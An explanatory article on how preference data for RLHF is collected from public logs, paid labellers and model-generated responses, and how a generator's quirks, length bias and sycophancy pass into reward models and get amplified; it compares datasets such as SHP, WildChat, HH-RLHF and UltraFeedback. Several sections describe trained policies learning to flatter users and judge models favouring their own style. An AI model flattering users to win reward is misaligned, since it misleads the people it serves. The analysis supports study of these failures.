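# Human-collected and model-generated dialogue as preference data, and how a generator's biases reach the reward model

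## How dialogue becomes preference data

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. A person, or another model, reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and training then shifts the language model towards the kind of response that was picked. Developers use the method where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, such as when judging whether a story is engaging. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was central to the success of ChatGPT in late 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes RLHF as one of several stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The method works because, as Lambert observes in the chapter *Preference Data*, both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

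Developers take the text for preference comparisons from public collections of conversations, from people they pay to chat with a model, or from language models that write responses on request. These sources differ in cost, in how well they cover what people want, and in whose habits they reflect. When one model writes thousands of responses, the same quirks appear in all of them, and a model trained on comparisons between those responses can learn the quirks along with the quality.

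### One dialogue through the pipeline

In an invented example, a man asks an assistant why his bread came out dense. The assistant asks how long the dough rose, and he says two hours, in a cold kitchen.

To train on an assistant's next reply, a developer starts with the context, which is the user's prompt and any earlier turns of the dialogue. For example, the context might be a user's question, a question the assistant asked in return, and the user's answer. Training needs thousands of contexts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind InstructGPT, reports that OpenAI took most of them from requests that customers typed into a test interface. For the very first models, hired labellers wrote the prompts, because customers at that time seldom phrased their requests as instructions.

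A language model, called the generator, then writes candidate responses to be compared in that context. Suppose it writes two. Response A compliments the man on a thoughtful question, explains that yeast works slowly in the cold, and tells him to wait until the dough has doubled. Response B leaves out the compliment and wrongly blames the flour.

A labeller reads both responses and picks response A because its advice is right. The record of that choice is the preference label, and the context, chosen response and rejected response together form a preference pair. As Lambert notes, the chosen response only has to be better than the alternatives shown. If both responses had wrongly blamed the flour, one of them could still have been recorded as chosen.

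With enough preference pairs, the developer fits a reward model, which reads a context and a response and returns a numerical score. The developer then uses the scores to train the policy (the language model being improved) or to filter its responses. If a baker later asks the policy about a loaf, it might open by congratulating her on a thoughtful question, even though no labeller asked for such praise.

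Real pipelines vary these steps. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses at once and had them rank them all, which gives six to 36 pairs per context. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs in batches, in which a pool of models writes candidates for each prompt, a selection rule picks two to compare, and an annotator labels the pair. The reward model then updates on all the data collected so far before the next batch begins.

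### Who fills which slot

A preference pair consists of a context, responses and a label, and a person or a model can supply any of these. "Human preference data" usually means that people supplied the labels and a language model wrote the responses. There are exceptions, such as older datasets built from online forums, where people wrote the responses too. Classifying data by who gave the preferences therefore doesn't show who wrote the responses. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) divides preference collection into human and model sources in this way, and its human category includes annotators labelling text written by people or by models.

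Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took the prompts for *HelpSteer3-Preference* from public logs of people's chats with assistants. They replaced the assistant's earlier turns in those chats with turns from their own pool of 17 models to keep ChatGPT's text out of the data, so the contexts are partly machine-written. Two different models from the pool wrote the competing responses, and three to five people labelled each comparison.

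Preference labels can also come from both people and models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people supply a core of "gold" labels, which guide language models acting as judges to produce a larger set of "silver" labels. In ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), human annotators start from a ranking produced by reward models, so their labels are hardly independent of those models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) supplements its human-labelled data with some pairs whose labels are determined by how the responses are generated. A weaker model writes the good response, and a stronger model writes a deliberately bad one.

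Cost is much of the reason developers use models instead of people to label preferences. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent.

Since every dataset is a combination, the three sources of dialogue are best defined by what each puts in each slot.

| Source | Context | Candidate responses | Preference label |
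|---|---|---|---|
| Public dialogue dataset | Logged chats or prompts that someone has already released | Those in the release (mostly model-written), or new ones | Those in the release, or new ones |
| Manually collected dialogue | Paid people write the user's turns, and a model writes the assistant's | A model, often an earlier version of the policy | Usually the same paid people |
| Generated candidate responses | Any origin | One or more language models that the developer picks | People or a judge |

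The standard example of manual collection is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers typed whatever they liked to a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose which one the conversation would continue with. Each choice labeled that turn, and the chosen reply became part of the context for the next. The crowdworkers wrote their half of the dialogue and made every judgment, but wrote none of the responses.

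The second and third rows of the table therefore overlap. The "human" and "synthetic" data compared in a trial may differ in one slot or all three, so readers need to check which.

### From pairs to scores, and from scores to a policy

Nearly all reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. Training minimizes this loss:

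$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the context, $y_w$ is the chosen response (w for winner), and $y_l$ is the rejected one (l for loser). $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score the reward model gives to response $y$ in context $x$, and $\theta$ are the model's adjustable parameters. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a probability.

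Suppose the reward model gives response A, the correct one about cold dough, a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that A wins is $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, and the loss on this pair is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise A's score and lower B's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Each response gets a single score, so the formula has no separate terms for the advice and the compliment.

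Developers then use the preferences in one of several ways. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in the InstructGPT work, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as, which keeps its responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. No person reads the new responses during this stage, so what the reward model has learned takes the place of human judgment.

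Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It applies the same form of loss to the policy itself, replacing the reward score with the ratio of the probability the policy gives a response to the probability a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. Training widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses, with the largest corrections on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Lambert stresses that DPO still fits an implicit reward model. The difference matters for inherited habits because DPO trains the policy directly on the generator's text, which under PPO reaches the policy only through the reward model's scores.

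In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The policy's parameters don't change. Rejection sampling selects responses in the same way, then fine-tunes the policy on them.

### On-policy data, noise, bias and amplification

On-policy data are preference pairs whose responses come from the model in training or a close relative. In reinforcement learning proper, the term covers only data from the latest version of the policy. Lambert justifies the looser usage on the grounds that models write differently, so comparing responses like a model's own gives guidance where that model will need it. But he admits that the need for such data "is not well documented". According to a rival idea, delta learning, the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses matters more than which model wrote them. The Olmo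 3 and SmolLM 3 teams applied this idea to their open models, taking chosen responses from a large Qwen model and rejected ones from a much smaller Qwen model.

In both recipes, very few writers produce the responses, which makes the distinction between noise and bias important. Noise is random error in the labels, and it is common. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports only about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers, where chance would give 50%. Some of this disagreement is honest difference of opinion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such labels as ground truth, since people make them under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. Random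 errors make the scores less precise, but over many pairs they don't systematically favour any particular feature.

Bias is a systematic lean towards a feature that is not part of the labelling standard, and it does not average out. It can start with the labeller. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to reward honesty, but they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a small bias, a shift from 50% to 53% in the probability of preferring one response. This shift is trivial for a single pair, but the paper argues that repeating it across a whole class of prompts gives the favoured pattern a steady advantage in reward. More data of the same kind would only make the reward model more confident in this preference.

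Bias can also come from the generator, even when the chosen response is better in every pair. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that datasets with only two generators risk such biases across the whole dataset. It proposes that no irrelevant feature should help predict which response was chosen. Compliments may appear in the bread data, for example, as long as they are equally common in chosen and rejected responses.

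Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data are the reverse. This is a reasonable first description of the labels, though people are known to favor long or flattering responses. But it barely covers the responses themselves, which models write in most data of either kind.

Amplification means that a feature becomes more frequent in the trained policy's outputs than it was in the generator's. Response length is a common example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly magnified a slight skew towards longer responses in the preference data. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), optimization can enlarge such a bias but does not create it, so the cause must lie in the learned reward and, ultimately, in the comparisons used to train it.

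Best-of-N sampling can make a generator's habit much more common. Suppose the generator of the baking advice pays a compliment in one response out of five, and its complimentary responses are also its best-informed ones. Labellers who judge only the baking advice will keep choosing responses with compliments, and the reward model will learn to score compliments highly. If the generator then produces 16 responses to a new question, the chance that at least one contains a compliment is about 97%. If the reward model always picks a complimentary response when there is one, compliments will appear in about 97% of the selected responses, up from 20% of the generator's original responses.

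### Which response won, and not why

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) traces this kind of failure to two properties of RLHF: the preference data consist of the model's own outputs, and pairwise comparisons "only indicate which response is better, not why". The man's labeller had a reason for choosing A, but the pair doesn't record it. The winner both "explains cold dough" and "opens with a compliment", and the loser does neither. A reward model can learn to separate these features only from other pairs, in which they don't occur together.

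Whether the dataset holds such pairs depends on who wrote the responses. Among a hundred human writers, many individual habits will cancel out, but a single generator has only one set of habits. The choice of writer also determines the data's coverage, meaning whether the candidates include the kinds of answer that people might prefer. If every candidate runs to four paragraphs, no label can favour a two-line reply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that when all the rejected responses are obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal and nothing about subtle truthfulness, and that when the pairs are too alike, the labels become noisy and expensive.

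More careful labellers would not have kept the compliment out of the bread data. The one who picked A made no mistake.

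## What the datasets' own records show

Most preference datasets come with a paper or a dataset card, a page of documentation published with the files. These records usually state who wrote the contexts and responses, who labelled them, and under what instructions.

Eight datasets cover the three sources of dialogue. The public ones include Stanford's Human Preferences Dataset (SHP), which takes questions, answers and votes from Reddit. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) and *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), also public, each contain about a million conversations between real users and chatbots.

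Anthropic released its crowdworkers' dialogues as HH-RLHF, where "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless". *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, an assistant that DeepMind trained on comparisons it collected. Volunteers built OpenAssistant, and NVIDIA hired specialists for HelpSteer3-Preference. The standard example of generated responses is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), whose labels also came from a model, GPT-4.

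| Dataset | Date | Contexts from | Responses from | Labels from | Size | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Posts from before 2023 | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit votes | 385,563 pairs | English |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April–August 2023 | Website visitors | 25 models | None | 1,000,000 conversations | 154 |
| WildChat | April 2023–May 2024 | Website visitors | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | None | 1,039,785 conversations | 68 |
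| HH-RLHF | 2022 | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | The same crowdworkers | 118,263 helpfulness pairs, plus harmlessness data | English |
| Sparrow | 2022 | Mostly a model playing both sides | Versions of Sparrow | Paid British raters | 49,861 comparisons | English |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | Volunteers | Volunteers | Volunteers | 66,497 conversations | 35 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Chatbot users, with the assistant's turns replaced | 17 models | 3–5 paid specialists per comparison | 40,476 comparisons | English and 13 others |
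| UltraFeedback | 2023 | Six public sets of instructions | 17 models | GPT-4 | 340,025 pairs | English |

The reported figures depend on what each source counts. Zheng and colleagues list HH-RLHF as 338,704 conversations, Cui and colleagues list it as 118,263 helpfulness pairs, and Stanford's card lists it as 91,000 examples. Zheng and colleagues find 154 languages in their own dataset. Zhao and colleagues find 65 in the same dataset, apparently because they ignore languages with only a handful of prompts.

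People wrote the responses in only two of the eight datasets, SHP and OpenAssistant. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) make the same distinction in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, though they describe SHP's writers only as "presumably human".

### What a Reddit vote measures

SHP draws its pairs from 18 Reddit forums where strangers answer each other's questions on subjects such as baking, engineering, history and law. The baking forum, AskBaking, supplies 47,647 of the pairs. Each pair consists of a post and two comments that reply to it. The chosen response is the comment with the higher score, which is upvotes minus downvotes plus one.

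Raw scores would partly reward speed, because an early comment has longer to collect votes. SHP's makers therefore kept a pair only when the later comment had the higher score. Suppose one reader blames the flour at nine o'clock and ends on 20 points, and another explains cold dough at eleven and ends on 35. The second comment won despite its late start, so the pair goes in. If the 35-point comment had come first, nobody could tell whether the advice or the head start had earned the extra points, so the pair would stay out. (The card gives the rule backwards in one place, but the data field for the time difference confirms this version.)

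This rule deals with timing but not with popularity. Reddit shows scores to everyone, and a high score attracts more upvotes. SHP's makers warn that people who voted without seeing the score might have picked different winners. A score of 35 therefore doesn't represent 35 independent judgments. It doesn't measure accuracy either, since most commenters cite no sources and voters may upvote a comment that is confident but wrong. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries.

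A few busy threads can make up a lot of the data. The makers took up to 50 comments from each post, so one post could in principle yield 1,225 pairs, with the same comment appearing in many of them. They suggest limiting the number of pairs per post and favouring pairs in which one score is at least double the other. A later release, Stanford NLP's SHP-2, adds data from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and has between one and ten million examples.

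None of the Reddit commenters agreed to help train a reward model. The makers scraped the text under Reddit's general terms, without a written agreement with the company. Those terms leave ownership with the users and grant only a revocable licence to copy and display what they wrote.

### Logs of real users

LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat provide contexts but no preference labels, so neither can be used as it stands to train a reward model. Zheng and colleagues suggest that developers keep the prompts and have other models write new answers, and NVIDIA did this with prompts from WildChat.

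Both teams collected their logs by running free chatbot websites that required no account. On Zheng and colleagues' site, visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. The default model, the small open Vicuna-13B, appears in 490,712 of the million conversations, and GPT-4 in only 7,304. The site also collected votes, but the team left them out of this release. A separate set of 33,000 conversations from the site's comparison mode, Chatbot Arena, includes people's preferences.

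Real users wrote the prompts in both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, but the two sites drew different users, and neither dataset is a representative sample of what people ask chatbots. Coding and software are the dominant topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users Zheng and colleagues describe as mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats its conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe the models with adversarial and explicit prompts early on. In a sample of English WildChat conversations, about 62% asked for help with writing and under 7% for code. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's free, anonymous access may have attracted people with lower incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted to push the model's limits. *Trust No Bot* (2024) also warns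 that this set-up may encourage sensitive or disallowed requests.

The toxicity figures fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over several datasets, and it flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users chose to share. A developer can filter such turns out, but the result depends heavily on the filter. When Zhao and colleagues added a second tool, at least one of the two flagged 10.46% of WildChat's user turns, but both flagged only 3.73%. Some of the material also comes from a small number of users. In WildChat, 211 people sent the most common jailbreak prompt (a text meant to get the model to break its rules) 3,903 times.

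WildChat's users had to consent twice before they could chat, while Zheng and colleagues relied on visitors accepting the site's terms of use. Neither method stops people from typing private details. Both teams tried to remove personal information, but *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) notes that WildChat conversations often still contain it. The latest version of WildChat leaves out some users who asked to be removed, so two studies of the dataset may have used different data.

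The model behind a log can change too. LMSYS-Chat-1M names the model in each conversation, but a name such as GPT-4 can cover several versions. WildChat's records list three dated versions each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In WildChat's first two months, the chatbot's turns were toxic more often than the users'. The chatbot's rate then fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI update on 27 June 2023. A developer who pooled replies from May and July under one name as candidate responses would be mixing two generators that differ in how often they produce toxic text.

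### Paying people to talk and to judge

A developer who hires people can choose them and set their instructions. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose their own subjects and worked in one of two modes. Glaese and colleagues explain that the workers picked either the better reply at each turn or, to draw out harmful behaviour, the worse one. They marked each choice on an eight-point scale, which Lambert says Anthropic reduced to a win or loss for training. Zheng and colleagues report that only 143 people contributed to the whole dataset.

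The responses come from an even narrower source, a single family of models. Shen and colleagues found that the two replies in a pair resemble each other much more often than in UltraFeedback. Many responses were also shaped by an earlier round of preference learning. According to a public list called *awesome llm human preference datasets*, Anthropic used a reward model trained on the first batch of labels to select the responses for 52,000 later comparisons. Another 22,000 comparisons came from a changing set of models, including some already trained with RLHF. The first crowdworkers' preferences therefore influenced which responses later crowdworkers could choose between.

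For Sparrow's preference task, DeepMind had a language model write even more of the conversation, the user's turns as well as the assistant's, and raters picked the best candidate for both. The prompt for the model playing the user describes someone "deeply curious" who asks natural follow-up questions, so the simulated users share a temperament. Most comparisons offered four responses, two of them backed by a web search. Glaese and colleagues report 32,405 of these, along with 6,034 comparisons with three options, 11,177 with two and 245 with five. They paired the winner of each comparison with every other option, and added 23,412 comparisons from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind project.

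In a separate task, people did write the user's turns. They held 14,576 conversations in which they tried to make Sparrow break one of 23 rules, such as never claiming to be human. The amount of data varies widely by rule, and some of the worst behaviour has the least, partly because DeepMind limited how much distressing material its raters saw. The rule against claiming feelings or opinions received 4,302 ratings, and the one against sexual aggression received 284. Raters could skip topics without penalty, and they said in only 12 of 533 surveys that the task had harmed their well-being more than similar work without harmful language.

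OpenAssistant is the only one of these projects in which people wrote both sides of an assistant-style conversation. According to the public list, it contains 161,000 messages and 461,000 quality ratings. The messages are arranged in conversation trees, which branch wherever volunteers wrote several replies to the same message. Wang and colleagues, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference team, place OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF among early datasets that suffered from limited quality control.

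Their own dataset has much stricter instructions. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software for code. Under the guidelines, they judge overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length should rarely matter, but they should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied responses. They also had to explain each choice in a sentence or two, which gives some of the reasons missing from a bare preference pair, although a standard reward model doesn't use these explanations.

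These explanations suggest that the labellers were thinking about length anyway. Wang and colleagues searched the explanations for keywords and found words about verbosity in 31% and words about correctness in 49%. Some labellers were probably complaining about padding, which the guidelines allow them to penalize as unclear, so the 31% figure doesn't prove that they broke the rules.

The company that supplies the labellers may also affect the labels. Labellers from Scale AI, who handled the English and coding tasks, often called one response clearly better, while those from Translated, who handled the other languages, hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains its labellers to be decisive, though easier prompts in the multilingual set could also explain the difference.

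### How far labellers agree

Reported agreement between raters varies widely across datasets, partly because the teams measured it differently. Sparrow's raters agreed on the best of three responses 67% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They had all completed a tutorial and passed comprehension checks, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

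Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, a similar measure that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. They credit strict recruitment and quality control, but they also calculated the figure after removing much of the disagreement. Each comparison had three to five labels, and they kept the three that agreed best. They dropped the comparison if those three still differed by more than two points on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other.

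This is a reasonable way to remove careless labels, but it also removes questions that thoughtful people disagree on. It can't correct a bias that all the labellers share, because they will agree on the labels it affects.

### Money and time

Manual collection is slow and expensive. Lambert's example of a small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. At ten dollars each, $500,000 would buy about 50,000 comparisons, roughly the number DeepMind collected for Sparrow. The developer and the supplier spend the first weeks settling the instructions, and the developer can expect to throw out more of the early data than of the later data. Lambert says teams hope to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week. If it isn't, they may have to spend the rest of the contract collecting comparisons between responses from a model they no longer trust.

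The expense also limits what outsiders can learn. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data, and as of 2026 Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released both all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The public records are therefore a poor guide to the data used to train leading commercial assistants.

### UltraFeedback, step by step

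Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 do the labelling to avoid these costs. They first gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, and others came from collections written by language models or from tests of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, responded to each instruction. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to much weaker open models such as Alpaca and Pythia. Each model also received a short principle to follow, such as being truthful, to make the responses more varied. The researchers wrote one principle by hand for each of four qualities, and GPT-4 wrote ten more for each.

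Cui and colleagues included large and small models from the same family in the pool because they worried that a reward model might learn to recognize one model's style instead of the quality of its answers. A large Llama model will often win its comparison and a small one will often lose, so phrases typical of Llama appear in both preferred and rejected answers. In the bread example, the equivalent would be adding a second, less knowledgeable generator that gives just as many compliments.

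GPT-4 then read each instruction with its four responses and scored every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used a written description of each score and had to explain the scores it gave. Each response's overall rating is the average of its four scores.

Suppose the four responses to an instruction are rated 4.75, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.0. Comparing every response with every other gives six pairs. Cui and colleagues obtained 340,025 pairs this way, just over five per instruction. Lambert describes a simpler method, common in datasets derived from UltraFeedback, that uses the highest-rated response as the chosen one and a random lower-rated response as the rejected one. This "binarized" version has one pair per instruction. It also changes which responses count as good, because the one rated 4.0 wins two comparisons in the full set but can never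 be chosen in the binarized one.

The defence against bias is incomplete for the strongest models in the pool. OpenAI's models had the best average scores for all four qualities, so their responses will often be chosen, along with any habits they contain. The pool had no weak OpenAI model whose responses were likely to show the same habits and be rejected. Vicuna may have partly made up for this, since its developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, but Cui and colleagues' design doesn't guarantee it. Binarizing probably makes the problem worse, because it keeps only the top response as a winner.

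GPT-4 also graded its own answers. Wang and colleagues point out that it tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. Cui and colleagues tested GPT-4's judgment against that of three students on 400 comparisons, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than two students agreed with each other (55% to 58%). With ties allowed, chance was 33%. But this result is weak evidence about bias, since a judge could agree with people this often and still favour its own style in close cases.

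### Keeping chatbots out of human data

All these comparisons between human and generated data assume that the people did their own work. Someone paid to judge or write responses can save time by asking a chatbot, and the dataset would record the chatbot's output as a person's. NVIDIA let its labellers use search engines to check facts but banned language models, and both its suppliers took steps to enforce the ban.

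The risk is probably greater where people write the responses, since writing takes longer than choosing. OpenAssistant appeared in April 2023, when its volunteers already had access to ChatGPT. SHP uses only posts from before 2023, so most of its text was written before ChatGPT's release or within weeks after it. This protects SHP better than OpenAssistant or a dataset of forum posts collected today.

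### What each source leaves out

Public data contains real people's questions, including ones that paid projects avoid. NVIDIA told its labellers to skip any request for medical, legal or financial advice, whereas SHP has 23,287 pairs from a legal advice forum and 7,219 from one where people ask doctors questions. Users need good answers on these subjects, but SHP's labels are only votes by strangers. SHP also has no follow-up turns, so a model can't learn from it when to ask the user a question.

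UltraFeedback has the same limitation, as it contains only single exchanges. Its makers could choose which models wrote the responses and deliberately vary their styles, which would be very hard to do with volunteers. But a single model assigned every label.

Manual collection is the best source of longer conversations. The contexts in HelpSteer3-Preference average 3.5 turns, and its guidelines allow a clarifying question to be the best response. But its labellers are not representative of people worldwide. About 85% of those who judged its general questions came from the United States, Britain or Canada. Sparrow's raters were all British residents with degrees.

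A developer has to examine the responses themselves to find out how often a generator's habits appear in the chosen responses compared with the rejected ones, because counts of pairs and measures of agreement don't include this information. Even then, the developer can't tell from the records how strongly a reward model will learn a habit, or whether a policy trained on one dataset will be better than a policy trained on another.

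## Training the same model on different datasets

The direct way to compare preference datasets is to train a copy of the same model on each one, with the same settings, and test all the copies. Apart from random variation between runs, any differences in the results must come from the data. But two datasets usually differ in their contexts, responses and labels all at once, so it is much easier to tell which dataset produced the better model than to tell why.

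### Fourteen datasets and one recipe

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early large comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, using models that are now well out of date. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Meta's Llama 2 that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They trained it with DPO on each of 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. They grouped the scores into six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The last column of the table below averages every category except safety.

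| Group | Dataset | Pairs | Average | Average without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | – | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| Web | SHP-2 | 500,000 | 56.9 | 50.2 |
| Web | StackExchange | 500,000 | 57.8 | 50.8 |
| Human | PRM800k | 6,949 | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| Human | Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
| Human | Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| Human | AlpacaFarm, human labels | 9,686 | 56.2 | 49.4 |
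| Human | HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| Human | HelpSteer | 9,270 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| Synthetic | AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | 19,465 | 56.9 | 50.4 |
| Synthetic | Capybara | 7,563 | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| Synthetic | Orca Pairs | 12,859 | 57.2 | 50.5 |
| Synthetic | Nectar | 180,099 | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| Synthetic | UltraFeedback, overall score | 60,908 | 60.3 | 53.9 |
| Synthetic | UltraFeedback, separate scores averaged | 60,908 | 61.0 | 54.8 |

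The synthetic datasets did best as a group, with a mean of 58.6, compared with 57.4 for the web datasets and 55.9 for the human datasets. People labeled the responses in the six human datasets, but models wrote them. Only the two web datasets contain answers written by people. The results are therefore better evidence about who should label responses than about who should write them.

Much of the human datasets' deficit comes from safety. Training on Chatbot Arena visitors' votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 data and to 58.1 with the 2024 data. Ivison and colleagues suspect that these volunteers generally preferred more toxic responses. Without the safety category, the 2023 Arena data beat every other human dataset and three of the six synthetic ones, and the gap between the human and synthetic groups shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.4. Developers have good reason to care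 about safety, but these low scores reflect the preferences of one group of volunteers and are weak evidence about human labels in general.

UltraFeedback ranks first whether or not safety is counted. Its better version raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6, but left factuality almost unchanged, as did every other dataset. Ivison and colleagues infer that preference training is good at teaching a model how to behave in a chat, but not new facts.

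The two versions of UltraFeedback allow an unusually clean comparison because they use the same prompts and candidate responses. In one version, the chosen response is selected by GPT-4's single overall score, and in the other by the average of its scores for separate qualities. Training on the second version gave a result 0.7 points better. HelpSteer, whose human labels also come from separate ratings, roughly matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth as many pairs. Ivison and colleagues conclude that rating each quality separately works better than asking for one overall judgment, although 0.7 points is a small margin.

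UltraFeedback kept its lead when the researchers cut the larger datasets, HH-RLHF, Nectar and StackExchange, to 60,908 pairs each, so size doesn't explain the lead. It was still 2.6 points ahead of Nectar, the runner-up. The researchers also trained with PPO on these four datasets and the 2023 Arena data. PPO raised the average score by 0.7 points and didn't change the ranking of the five datasets.

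### Five datasets and eight models

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on eight newer models with one to eight billion parameters. They used DPO, kept each model's settings the same across datasets, and averaged scores from 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and code.

The largest dataset, TuluDPO, combines 272,898 pairs from several sources, including UltraFeedback. ORPO is a mixture of 44,218 pairs. Code-Preference-Pairs contains about 55,000 comparisons between a working program and a version with deliberately inserted bugs. The other two datasets are UltraFeedback itself and HelpSteer2, a human-rated predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference.

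| Model | Before DPO | TuluDPO | ORPO | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 | Code pairs | UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.09 | 53.96 | 52.09 | 51.39 | 50.44 | 50.16 | 56.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.55 | 59.56 | 58.52 | 58.39 | 57.02 | 58.11 | 62.05 |
| Apertus 8B | 44.90 | 47.66 | – | – | 45.38 | 45.06 | 49.60 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.04 | 48.27 | – | – | 45.78 | 46.51 | 50.02 |
| SmolLM 3 3B | 46.61 | 50.87 | – | – | 46.51 | 45.92 | 52.04 |
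| Instella 3B | 43.53 | 45.59 | – | – | 43.94 | 43.72 | 46.88 |
| SmolLM 2 1.7B | 34.04 | 35.31 | – | – | 33.66 | 32.63 | 36.57 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33.29 | 37.63 | – | – | 34.99 | 35.30 | 38.74 |

The dashes mark scores that Djuhera and colleagues report inconsistently. For those six models, the ORPO and UltraFeedback figures are swapped between their main table and their appendix.

Among the five original datasets, TuluDPO gave the best result on every model. HelpSteer2 raised scores by less than a point on five models and by 1.7 points on one, and slightly lowered them on the other two.

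HelpSteer2's weak showing may be due to its small size and the similarity of its paired responses, rather than to its human labels. It has only 10,681 prompts, while TuluDPO has about 25 times as many pairs. The two responses in a HelpSteer2 pair also tend to be close in quality. When Djuhera and colleagues scored every response with a reward model, the differences between chosen and rejected responses in HelpSteer2 clustered around zero. If two answers both attribute dense bread to the cold kitchen, and one is slightly better worded, even an accurate label on that pair would teach a model very little.

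Researchers also partly determine the labels. HelpSteer2's annotators rated individual responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Djuhera and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs by comparing mean scores. If verbosity counts towards the mean, a longer response could score higher than a more helpful one that the annotators would have chosen in a direct comparison. Ivison and colleagues left verbosity out of the mean when they made pairs from the original HelpSteer in the same way.

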